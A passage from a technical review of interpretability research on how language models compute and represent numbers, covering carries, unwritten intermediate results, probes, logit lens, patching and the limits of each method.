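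When plotted, the hidden states at the space before the thousands digit form a ring. In the fourth layer, a state's position around the ring follows the incoming carry, which ranges from 0 to 30 in the data. If the 31 values were evenly spaced, neighbours would be less than 12 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for ten digits. By the last layer, the states are grouped by output digit instead, so reading the carry depends heavily on the choice of layer.

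Satariyan and colleagues tested whether the network uses this state by patching it between products with different carries but the same column sum, or the closest available. If the column sum is 47 and the carry is 10, the running sum is 57 and the digit is 7. A patch from a product with a carry of 5 should change the running sum to 52 and the digit to 2. For the thousands digit, patching only the space before it produced the predicted digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other token in those layers had almost no effect. Matching the column sums was essential, since patching in an average state from unmatched products gave the predicted digit only about 10% of the time.

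The carry for the ten-thousands digit first appears at the space before the hundred-thousands digit. The network writes the hundred-thousands digit first, and that digit depends on the same carry. Patching this space worked in 36–39% of cases in the third and fourth layers. Patching the space before the ten-thousands digit had no effect until the fifth layer, where it worked in only 15% of cases.

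These patches can't distinguish the carry from the running sum. When both products have a column sum of 47, the patched state leads to the same digit whether it contains the carry 5 or the running sum 52. Satariyan and colleagues point out that patching between products with different column sums could distinguish the two.

The network's remaining mistakes are mostly in the two middle digits and almost always off by one. Either a carry that is off by one or a small error in the digit's own angle would cause this. Pretrained language models make different mistakes. *Close enough?* (2026) found that multiplication errors in small models occur at all values of the carry potential, instead of clustering near the thresholds like the addition errors Wen and colleagues studied. Qwen models also preserved whether a digit was even or odd better than its exact value, though Llama and Gemma models of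 similar size did not. An error of one always changes whether a digit is even or odd, so a slightly wrong carry can't be the main source of Qwen's errors.

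## Results of earlier steps in multi-step problems

A carry arises within a single calculation, but many problems need several calculations in a row, as in b = 2 + 3, a = 1 + b, a = ?. A model can write b = 5 before a = 6, or it can answer 6 immediately. If it answers immediately, it may have represented the 5 in a hidden state or reached 6 some other way.

### Reading hidden states through the output layer

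When a model solves 4 × (2 + 3) = without writing the intermediate 5, researchers can look for the 5 by checking what the model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaMA 3.2-3B in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, using problems of this form with digits from 1 to 9 and two different operations. They analysed only the 4,401 of 8,547 problems that the model answered correctly. In 2,799 of these (63.6%), the result of the first step was the highest-scoring token at some layer between 16 and 27.

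Their method is the logit lens, which Zhou and colleagues used to follow the answer to a single addition. It multiplies the hidden state after layer $\ell$ by the model's output table $W_U$, which has one row per token:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)})$$

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard length, as the model does before its own output. The lens is in effect a linear classifier whose weights come from the model, so it needs no training. This is an advantage because a trained probe can learn to add the 2 and the 3 itself. If a hidden state held only copies of these two numbers, we would expect the lens to rank 2 or 3 first, rather than 5.

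However, the lens misses numbers that aren't yet in output form, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a critical limitation. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer and works at much earlier layers. But *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) warns that the tuned lens would pull readings toward the final answer, because it is trained to match the model's final output. In the example, it would favour the 6 over the 5.

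The 63.6% could therefore understate or overstate how often the model computes the first step. The model may have computed it in the other 36.4% of problems without the lens detecting it. Some of the detections may also be trivial. In 17 of the 81 possible products of two nonzero digits, one digit is 1, so the product equals the other digit. In 4 + 3 × 1, a copied 3 would count as the result of the first step. In (2 + 3) × 1, the 5 is also the final answer. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues don't mention excluding such problems.

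One finding suggests that the result of the first step is calculated rather than copied. It always reached first place after an MLP. In GPT-NeoX, Baeumel and colleagues found that numbers copied from the question reached first place after an attention block instead.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also removed the attention output from one layer at a time. When they removed it from layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the problems wrong. Removing it from any of several later layers made the intermediate result appear less often. They never changed the intermediate result, so their experiments don't show whether the model uses the 5 to get its answer.

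### Before and during the written reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, investigated when the 5 first appears in models that do write out their reasoning. Each problem is a row of short equations like those in the example, in a fixed format with varying letters, signs and single-digit values. After three worked examples, the model writes a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, b = 5, a = 1 + b, a = 1 + 5, a = 6.

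They trained a separate linear classifier for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not learn by heart that 2 + 3 goes with 5. These are the best scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Order in the question | Value | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 + 3, then a = 1 + b | b | 49.2% | 100% |
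| b = 2 + 3, then a = 1 + b | a | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| a = 1 + b, then b = 2 + 3 | b | 50.5% | 100% |
| a = 1 + b, then b = 2 + 3 | a | 17.9% | 97.4% |

Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed once a probe reads it with more than 90% accuracy. They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems that give the equation for *a* first. By that standard, none of the models had computed either value before the reasoning began.

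The scores for a are probably no better than guessing. Five of the nine models score exactly 17.8%, as they would if the probes always chose the most common answer. The scores for b are clearly higher, from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67.4% in Qwen2.5 32B. But the accuracy depends little on whether the answer requires the value. When the question also contained an irrelevant equation such as c = 4 + 5, the probes for Qwen2.5 7B read c with 43.7% accuracy and b with 47.7%.

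The researchers then patched hidden states from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time, without changing the written text. Patching the reasoning often changed the final answer, but patching the question rarely did. The 5 in b = 5 depended on the restated equation just before it and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. The 5 in a = 1 + 5 depended on the written b = 5, so the model seems to read the 5 from the text instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

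From these results, Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute each value while they write, and that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation. The patching supports part of this conclusion by showing that Qwen uses the written steps when they are there. But the reasoning repeats 2 + 3 immediately before the 5, so even if the model had computed the 5 earlier, it could compute it again from the text. The test therefore can't rule out an earlier computation.

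Direct answers are harder to explain with their account. Qwen2.5 7B solved 77.8% of the problems without writing any steps, yet the best probe before the answer read b with only 69.1% accuracy. Either the model can solve some problems without b, or it represents b in a form the probe often misses.

### A digit that is present but hard to read

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that probes can miss even a number stated in the question. The test uses minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. For the example, these would be ten versions, from b = 2 + 0 to b = 2 + 9. The rest of the text is identical, so any difference between the ten hidden states at a later token must come from the changed digit. Merin subtracts the average of the ten states from each state and trains a linear classifier on the results.

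Merin did this with school-level word problems, reading the last token of the prompt in two ordinary Qwen models and two looped Ouro models, which run the same layers several times. The classifier had to read the digit in kinds of problem it had not trained on. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, did far worse:

| Accuracy for the copied digit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
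|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | 88% | 85% | 92–97% | 79% |
| Standard probe, up to 77 questions | 12–14% | 13–27% | 15–23% | 14–17% |
| Best standard probe, 5,249 questions | 19% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| Best standard probe, 45,249 questions | – | 52% | – | 31% |

The digit is hard to read because it changes the hidden state so little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question is 5–7% of the spread between questions. Subtracting the average of the versions removes the influence of the wording, but it requires other versions of the same question. The method can therefore show that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a new prompt.

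The presence of a value in a network is only weak evidence that the network uses it to solve the problem. Merin added the sentence "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 red benches" and varied either the number or the colour. In Ouro-1.4B, minimal pairs recovered both almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, although both were irrelevant to the problem.

The standard probe fails when the wording of the problems varies. On bare additions, which differ only in their numbers, it read both numbers with 96–100% accuracy. Kudo and colleagues' problems also have a fixed format, but even there their probe can miss a number. At the last token of the question, it read the first digit of b's equation (the 2 in the example) with 59% accuracy, although minimal pairs identified it every time. By the 90% standard, this digit would not count as represented in the model, even though it was in the question.

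A linear probe can predict a sum accurately even when the hidden state holds only copies of the two numbers being added. A probe that outputs 5 may be adding a stored 2 and 3 itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has computed the sum.

### Five questions about a candidate value

Merin therefore tests a candidate such as b with problems in which both digits vary, and asks five questions:

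1. Can a probe read the value better than copies of the digits would allow? For comparison, Merin trains the same probe on a plain list of the digits. If the hidden state does better, the model has combined the digits somehow.
2. Does the value follow the operation? Every problem has a twin with a minus sign in place of the plus. The sum should stand out in one and the difference in the other.
3. Is the effect stronger than generic mixing? A network that multiplies and adds its inputs at random makes many combinations readable, including ones it doesn't need.
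4. Is the value easier to read than every other combination of the inputs? Merin reports this but doesn't count it in the verdict.
5. Does the model use the value?

The test for the operation starts by removing the copies from the hidden states by regression. On the plus problems, $D_+$ is the share of the remaining variance that the sum explains minus the share that the difference explains. On the minus problems, $D_-$ is the same comparison the other way round. The result is their average:

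$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_+ + D_-)$$

If a model simply favoured differences, $D_-$ would rise and $D_+$ would fall by the same amount, leaving $I$ unchanged. A value passes if both quantities are positive and $I$ is at least 30% of the share that the needed value explains. Merin chose the 30% threshold using 420 artificial data sets that contained copies and generic mixing but no computed value. The highest ratio among them was 19%.

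To test for use, Merin replaces part of the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with the corresponding part from a partner problem, an intervention called a clamp:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{partner}} - \mathbf{h})$$

The columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the directions that hold b, after removing any overlap with the directions that hold the copied digits. If the overlap remained, the clamp could change the answer by changing the copied 3. Merin counts b as used if the clamp succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than a clamp on random directions.

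### Controls where the answer is known

Merin checked these tests in places where the model certainly computes or uses a value. Clamping one token before Qwen2.5 7B wrote b made the model write the partner's b in 61% of pairs. Clamping at the written b changed a, which came four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. Random directions had no effect at either position. Merin concedes that both results are nearly guaranteed, because b is the next token at the first position and the current token at the second.

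A control in which the prompt doesn't state the value is more convincing. To complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", the model needs to work out the country. Clamping the country to a different one at the city's token changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Yet replacing the entire hidden state there had no effect up to layer 20, so the model wasn't using the country at that position in those layers.

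The clamp also revealed that all five small transformers Merin trained on arithmetic mod 23 held a value they had not written out. The models used this value eight tokens later.

The original test for the operation, which compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, failed its control because it did not detect that b had been computed one token before the model wrote it. At that point, probes could read even random functions of the two digits with 99–100% accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the sum from them. The version based on variance passed new controls in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B and gave no false positives in another 420 artificial data sets. In the small transformers, however, it also gave a positive result where the value was present but unused, so a positive result is evidence only that the value is present.

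### Whether the 5 is carried forward

Merin then applied the protocol to Kudo and colleagues' problems in Qwen2.5 7B. The kind of probe Kudo and colleagues used did slightly better than in their study, reading b with 64% accuracy and a with 32% before the written reasoning. By then the model had clearly combined the two digits in b's equation. The test for the operation favoured the difference on both addition and subtraction problems. The same pattern appeared in the controls three tokens before the model wrote b, so the test was inconclusive and doesn't show that b is absent.

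A shorter form of reasoning, b = 5, a = 6, gave a clearer result because it doesn't repeat 2 + 3. The last token of b's equation is the 3. Replacing the whole hidden state at that token changed the value written for b in 96% of pairs, as did replacing only the directions for the copied 3. Replacing the directions for b, with the copy removed, changed the value in 2% of pairs. With the copy left in, it changed in 30%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model had already computed the 5.

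For direct answers, the clamp was too weak to be conclusive, because removing the copies and the answer left only 35–54% of b's directions. Merin then replaced whole hidden states, which avoids having to choose directions.

Suppose the partner problem is b = 2 + 2, a = 2 + b. Its answer is also 6, but its b is 4. If the model carries forward only the value of b, moving the partner's hidden states into the original problem should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. Merin replaced the states in every layer at all five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer.

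This test can't detect a finished answer that the model carries forward, since both answers are 6. Merin therefore repeated it with partners such as b = 2 + 2, a = 1 + b, whose answer is 5. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model produced the predicted answer:

| Hidden states replaced | Equal answers | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs between the problems | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
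| All five tokens after b's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
| Only the "=" just before the answer position | – | 5.4–5.8% |

The model therefore takes the 2 and the 3 from their own tokens in late layers, rather than carrying the 5 forward by itself. Replacing a digit's hidden state after layer 22 of 28 still changed many answers, but replacing it after layer 23 changed almost none. Given the 8% in the last column, a weak early form of the answer may still exist, mostly at the "=" just before the answer position.

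This is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about b, but the support comes from patching rather than from their probe. When the model answered directly, the probe read b with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the question, where replacing the whole state changed nothing. Their claim is mainly about problems with written reasoning, and for those Merin's protocol can't determine whether the model holds b beforehand. The re-test also covers only one of their nine models, and its patching experiments use only small sums that the model got right and might have memorised.

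Despite this result, the model could still form a 5 in the last few layers at the answer position, which Merin's test does not rule out. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found intermediate results in the later layers of LLaMA 3.2-3B, and Feucht and colleagues showed by intervention that Llama 3.1 8B uses an unwritten sum, such as 14, to work out a month. A model can compute in two steps at a single token without passing the first result from one token to another.

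### Looped models

Looped models might be able to do more steps without writing them out, because each pass through the layers could carry out one step. Ouro-1.4B can make up to four passes. When it had to answer word problems directly, its accuracy was 6.5% after one pass, 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain comes from the second pass, which also helps on tests without arithmetic, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of unwritten steps.

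Merin looked for the result of the first step in problems such as this one: Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The first step gives 60 and the answer is 47. Just before Ouro wrote the last digit of the answer, its hidden state contained a signal that matched the sum when a friend gave Maya stickers and the difference when the friend took them. The signal scored 63% on Merin's test, above the 30% needed to pass, but it made up less than 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11–15% in the controls where a model was about to write the value.

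Even this signal may not be the result of a first step, because adding the 13 back to the answer also gives 60, and no probe can distinguish the two. Clamping the signal changed the digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. Merin calls it unresolved whether Ouro uses the signal. The test was inconclusive at the end of the sentence about the second 30, where a running total of 60 might be expected.

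*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined another looped model, Huginn, using the logit lens and a second readout that first passes the hidden state through the model's last two layers. The logit lens showed no intermediate values, as Merin notes. Huginn's accuracy on direct answers also stays flat when it makes more passes, so it may not have computed any intermediate values.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

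Some developers train models to reason in hidden vectors instead of words. One such method, CODI, trains a single network in two ways at once. In one, it writes out every step. In the other, it produces a fixed number of hidden vectors and then gives only the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used it to train a three-layer transformer with six hidden vectors on the recursion

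$$s_t = (s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1) \bmod 50$$

If $s_1 = 2$ and the inputs are 3 and 4, the states are 2, 7 and 29. The 7 is an intermediate result, like the unwritten 5.

On such two-step problems, a linear probe could read the intermediate state from all six hidden vectors with nearly perfect accuracy. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 36–71%. Probes could not read the last input, here 4, from the hidden vectors, but they could read it at the answer position, where the network combines it with the 7.

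To test which vectors affect the answer, Liang and Pan swapped in activations from a problem with the same last input but a different intermediate state. The model then gave the other problem's answer in 90% of cases when the swap was at the marker before the first vector, 80% at the first vector and 72% at the second. By the fifth vector, this fell to 0.5%, although the intermediate state was still readable there.

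The later vectors still contain usable information, however. When the researchers blocked the answer position's access to the markers and to every vector except the fifth, the network still answered 47% of the problems correctly. It can use the fifth vector but normally gets the state from earlier ones. A swap with no effect may therefore mean only that the same information is available elsewhere.

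With three steps, both intermediate states became readable in most training runs. From four steps on, only the last one or two did, even in problems with 31 steps. The modulus also made a large difference:

| Modulus | Factors | Written steps | Hidden vectors | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 47 | prime | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
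| 49 | 7 × 7 | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

These accuracies combine problems of all lengths up to 31 steps. With prime moduli, the readable states disappeared along with the accuracy.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer depends on earlier steps. Multiplying by 10 mod 50 leaves only five possible results, which removes most of the information about earlier steps, so the network can rely on the last few. With a prime modulus, no nonzero multiplier erases any information, so the network has to use the whole sequence. The explanation also fits the low scores for 46 and 49, which aren't prime. Only one of the 45 possible multipliers mod 46, 23 itself, erases the remainder mod 23, and only the six multiples of 7 erase any information mod 49.

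The same pattern appeared when random lookup tables replaced the arithmetic. When every table was one-to-one, so that no step erased information, the states were no longer readable in long problems.

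## What a successful probe for a computed number shows

Liang and Pan could read an intermediate state from a hidden vector that almost never affected the network's answer. A network may therefore not use a result that a probe can read. It may not even have computed that result, because a probe can sometimes do the calculation itself.

### What a probe can get from copies

Suppose a network has to add $a$ and $b$, and its hidden state at the equals sign so far holds only a copy of each number. The state is then the sum of a vector that depends on $a$ alone and a vector that depends on $b$ alone:

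$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{f}(a) + \mathbf{g}(b)$$

The output of a linear probe on this state is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + c = \left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}(a) + c\right) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}(b) = u(a) + v(b)$$

The probe's output has the form $u(a) + v(b)$, whatever its weights. The size of the sum has this form, with $u(a) = a$ and $v(b) = b$. So does the logarithm of the product, because $\log(a \times b) = \log a + \log b$. If the copies of $a$ and $b$ are detailed enough, a probe can read either quantity before the network has added or multiplied anything.

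A two-class classifier checks whether such an output is above zero, which is enough to compute some quantities that look more complicated. For two digits, $a + b - 9.5$ is positive exactly when their sum produces a carry, so Yan's nearly perfect carry probes in Llama 3 8B could have worked from copies of the numbers. $\log a - \log b$ is positive exactly when $a$ is larger, so Yuchi and colleagues' classifier could have made the comparison itself.

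Parity is different. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose the probe should give a positive score when the sum is odd and a negative one when it is even:

| $a$ | $b$ | Score | Sum | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $u(0) + v(0)$ | even | negative |
| 0 | 1 | $u(0) + v(1)$ | odd | positive |
| 1 | 0 | $u(1) + v(0)$ | odd | positive |
| 1 | 1 | $u(1) + v(1)$ | even | negative |

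The two scores for even sums add up to $u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1)$, and so do the two scores for odd sums. To classify all four sums correctly, the probe would need one total to be negative and the other positive, so no weights can work. The probe can get at most three of the four right, for instance by labelling every sum odd except 0 + 0. The same argument applies to any choice of one even and one odd value for each number, so 75% is also the limit over all pairs of digits from 0 to 9.

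A linear classifier can't read the units digit of $a + b$ perfectly from copies of $a$ and $b$ either. For any fixed $a$, the units digit takes each value once as $b$ runs from 0 to 9. Over all 100 pairs, the correct digit therefore gets the same total score as the digit one higher (counting 0 as one higher than 9). A perfect classifier would have to score the correct digit higher for every pair, which would make the correct digit's total larger.

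A probe can score well even if the network holds only copies of the two numbers. A classifier that sees only the size of $a + b$ can assign a different digit to each sum from 5 to 14, which gets 75 of the 100 pairs right. An accuracy of 70% would therefore not show that the network had combined the numbers, even though guessing is expected to get only 10%. Merin's comparison with a plain list of the digits guards against drawing that conclusion.

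Even a score above that level shows only that the network combined the numbers in some way. When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, the parity of their sum is $a + b - 2ab$, so if a network represents both inputs and computes $ab$ for another purpose, a linear readout can also recover the parity. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes this effect in a small network that computes whether both of two inputs are on. A linear readout can also recover whether exactly one is on, though it needs much larger weights than a readout for a single input.

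Something similar may happen in language models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses probes on LLaMA-2-13B that detect whether exactly one of two unrelated features is present, although the model has no obvious use for this information. One suggested explanation is that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model got at most 75% accuracy, which a probe that only detects whether at least one of the features is present would also reach.

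### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from its ELMo vector. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 tags, the same one wherever it appeared. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

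| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising words.

A control task for numbers might assign 375 the random digit 2 in every sentence. If 375 appears only in the test set, a probe cannot learn this assignment from the training set, and control accuracy stays near chance. Holding out whole numbers, as Kadlčík and colleagues did, already prevents this kind of memorisation. Control tasks matter more when the same numbers appear in both training and test sentences, or when a task has few possible questions, such as the 100 sums of two digits.

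For regression probes, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values among the examples and calculates

$$1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{control error}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than with shuffled targets. Wallace and colleagues did not run this control, but their probe's error of 293 on random vectors can serve as a rough substitute. GloVe's error of 14 then gives a score of 0.95.

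Control tasks can expose a false success. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for an object's colour had the right answer among its top ten predictions 82–88% of the time, depending on the model, but it scored 88–99% with random labels.

But a high control score may also come from the vector rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that vectors may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. A word's control label depends on the word's identity, which its vector usually contains. Merin's probes read even random functions of two digits almost perfectly, which suggests that the hidden state identified the exact pair.

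A probe's low score on random control labels doesn't show that the network did the calculation. If the network only stores copies of $a$ and $b$, the probe can learn to add them itself. Because addition is a real rule, this probe would work on new pairs and fail on random labels, so it would have high selectivity even though the network never added the numbers.

### Four claims about the same quantity

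In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Anshul Kumar and colleagues argue that probe accuracy mixes up four claims:

- Decodability: a probe can read the quantity.
- Shape: its values form a particular shape, such as a circle.
- Ownership: the shape belongs to this quantity and not to a related one.
- Causal use: the model's output depends on the shape.

They tested all four on two-digit additions and multiplications that GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B answered correctly. They took hidden states from five layers at the final equals sign and examined 108 quantities, including digits, carries and column sums. They repeated the analysis after removing the direction for the answer token and after rescaling all the states to the same length. Each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and treatment counts as one case.

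In the example 23 × 17 = 391, the units digit of the answer, 1, comes from the units partial product, 3 × 7 = 21.

One test of whether the units digit is decodable starts by averaging the hidden states separately for problems whose answers end in 0, in 1, and so on. The digit counts as decodable if these averages differ along at least one direction by more than they do in 99% of 1,000 random relabelings. With unaltered hidden states, 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%) passed, 155 had too few problems to test, and 20 failed. This standard is low, because the averages can differ even when a probe would often be wrong on individual problems.

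The researchers test for shape by fitting six candidates, including a line, a circle and a helix, and comparing the best one with a smooth curve. They accept that shape if the data are at least about 150 times as probable under it as under the curve. The best fit was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, and a torus in 230. This method can't identify shapes that aren't on its list.

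To test whether a shape is owned or inherited, they list each quantity's related quantities in advance. For the units digit of 23 × 17 = 391, these include 23 and 17, their units digits, the partial product 21 and the carry 2. They then remove from the hidden states the directions that separate the values of these related quantities, and fit the shape again. If the shape's advantage over the smooth curve grows, they call it owned, and otherwise inherited. They classified 1,077 of 1,330 cases (81%) as inherited.

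To test whether the model uses the shape, they replace the part of the hidden state along the shape's directions with that part's average. The shape passes if this changes the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than the same replacement along random directions does. On average, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points when they replaced all the probe's directions and by 7.7 points when they replaced only the shape's. The shape therefore accounted for about 61% of the drop with at most five directions, while the probe typically had nine. This share was 69% in GPT-J and 42% in Llama.

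Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. Some are the same result under different treatments, so the 46 cases cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. Only 17 of the 46 concern intermediate results of written arithmetic. Of the rest, 17 concern the numbers in the question, 2 their digits, and 10 simple functions of the numbers, such as the larger of the two.

### How much the ownership test proves

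The 81% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined ownership. Among products of two digits, only 1, 21 and 81 end in 1. The average hidden state for answers ending in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the states for these three partial products:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{digit } 1} = p_{1}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{product } 1} + p_{21}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{product } 21} + p_{81}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{product } 81}$$

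where the weights $p$ are their shares of the problems. Any direction that separates the units digits must therefore also separate the partial products, and removing the directions for the partial products removes the digit's shape as well.

This would happen even in a model that had a separate circle for the answer's last digit and used it to choose the answer. The partial products would differ along that circle too, so the test would remove it and it would count as inherited. The units digit of the product was inherited in all 30 cases, as the researchers expected from the arithmetic. The result shows how the two quantities are related, but not how the model represents them.

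None of the 217 cases for answer digits and carries was owned. Some of these results follow from the definitions. For example, the units carry in a multiplication depends only on the units partial product. The rule also counts a shape as inherited even if its advantage shrinks but remains large. It can err in the other direction too, because a shape can look owned if the list omits the quantity it comes from.

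The test is more informative when no single related quantity determines the result. If the hidden state held only copies of two digits, removing the directions for both would leave nothing of their sum. In GPT-J's layer 20, the researchers tested the sum of the tens digits, which is 3 for 23 + 17. Removing the directions for the two tens digits took away 70% of the variation in the probe's directions, but the ribbon's advantage over the smooth curve nearly doubled. Replacing the ribbon's directions with their average lowered accuracy by 35.5 points. These results are good evidence that the model had combined the digits and that its answer depended on these directions.

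Part of the effect measured in the causal test could come from how much the change disturbs the model. Five random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.1% of the variation in a typical state, so changing them disturbs the model much less than changing the shape's directions.

All the hidden states also came from the equals sign. Replacing the probe's directions there in layer 4 changed accuracy by less than two points. But in GPT-J, most of the heads that copy the numbers to the equals sign are in layers 9 to 14. In earlier layers, the model could be using the numbers at their own tokens, which this experiment did not test.

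### Removing or replacing part of a hidden state

Removing a quantity from a hidden state tests whether the model's output depends on it, but other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer from Chinchilla 7B during factual recall made another attention layer's effect stronger. A small change in the output can therefore understate how much the intact model uses a component.

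Removing a component can also exaggerate its importance, because researchers have to put another value in its place. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares setting a component to zero with setting it to its average. These replacements shift the model by different amounts and can take it outside its normal range.

The effect can also come from only part of a probe's direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into features. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

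Patching a whole hidden state inserts a state that the model itself produced. This can show that a token position matters, but not which quantity there is responsible, because copies of the inputs 2 and 3 move along with any computed 5. Patching only selected directions is more specific, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have.

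For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for odd sums and −1 for even sums, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would answer "odd" if it were positive. An odd sum gives the state (1, 0) and an even sum gives (−1, 0). Patching from the odd sum into the even one along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,1)$$

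The second entry is now positive, so the model answers "odd". Yet replacing the whole state would give (1, 0), which has no effect. The diagonal direction combines information that the model does not use with a normally inactive pathway.

Makelov and colleagues studied how a model keeps track of names in a sentence, and found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to that task. They argue that patches in the residual stream, where most researchers studying numbers intervene, are less prone to this problem.

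Comparing a partial patch with a whole-state patch helps to detect it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the second entry by −1, which cancels the +1 from the other diagonal.

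Researchers often train a direction to have a large effect on the output, which can make its effect larger than that of the whole state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on the state just before the output had three times the whole state's effect on a film-review task. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training the direction to match the whole state's effect instead.

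An excess can also occur without such training. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had a slightly larger effect than the full hidden state when GPT-J calculated $a \bmod 2$. By this standard, the difference isn't evidence that the helix captures parity especially well.

### Unnatural states and flexible maps

A patch can also produce a hidden state that the model never has on real inputs. On a circle of ten digits with radius 1, 0 has a cosine of 1 and 2 has a sine of 0.95. Combining these two coordinates gives a point outside the circle, 1.38 from the centre, which a circular probe would read as a 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods produce unnatural states. Such states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can activate pathways that ordinary inputs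 don't. This is a concern for Levy and Geva's digit flips, which greatly enlarged part of the hidden state.

Researchers can also intervene through a learned nonlinear map between hidden states and the variables of a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, such interventions reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. A flexible map can perform the computation itself, as a flexible probe can.

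### Interventions with a specific prediction

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness (how fully it changes the intended quantity) and selectivity (how little it changes anything else). To turn 375 into 325, an intervention has to replace the 7 with a 2 and leave the 3 and 5 alone. Doing nothing would be perfectly selective but not at all complete, so the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

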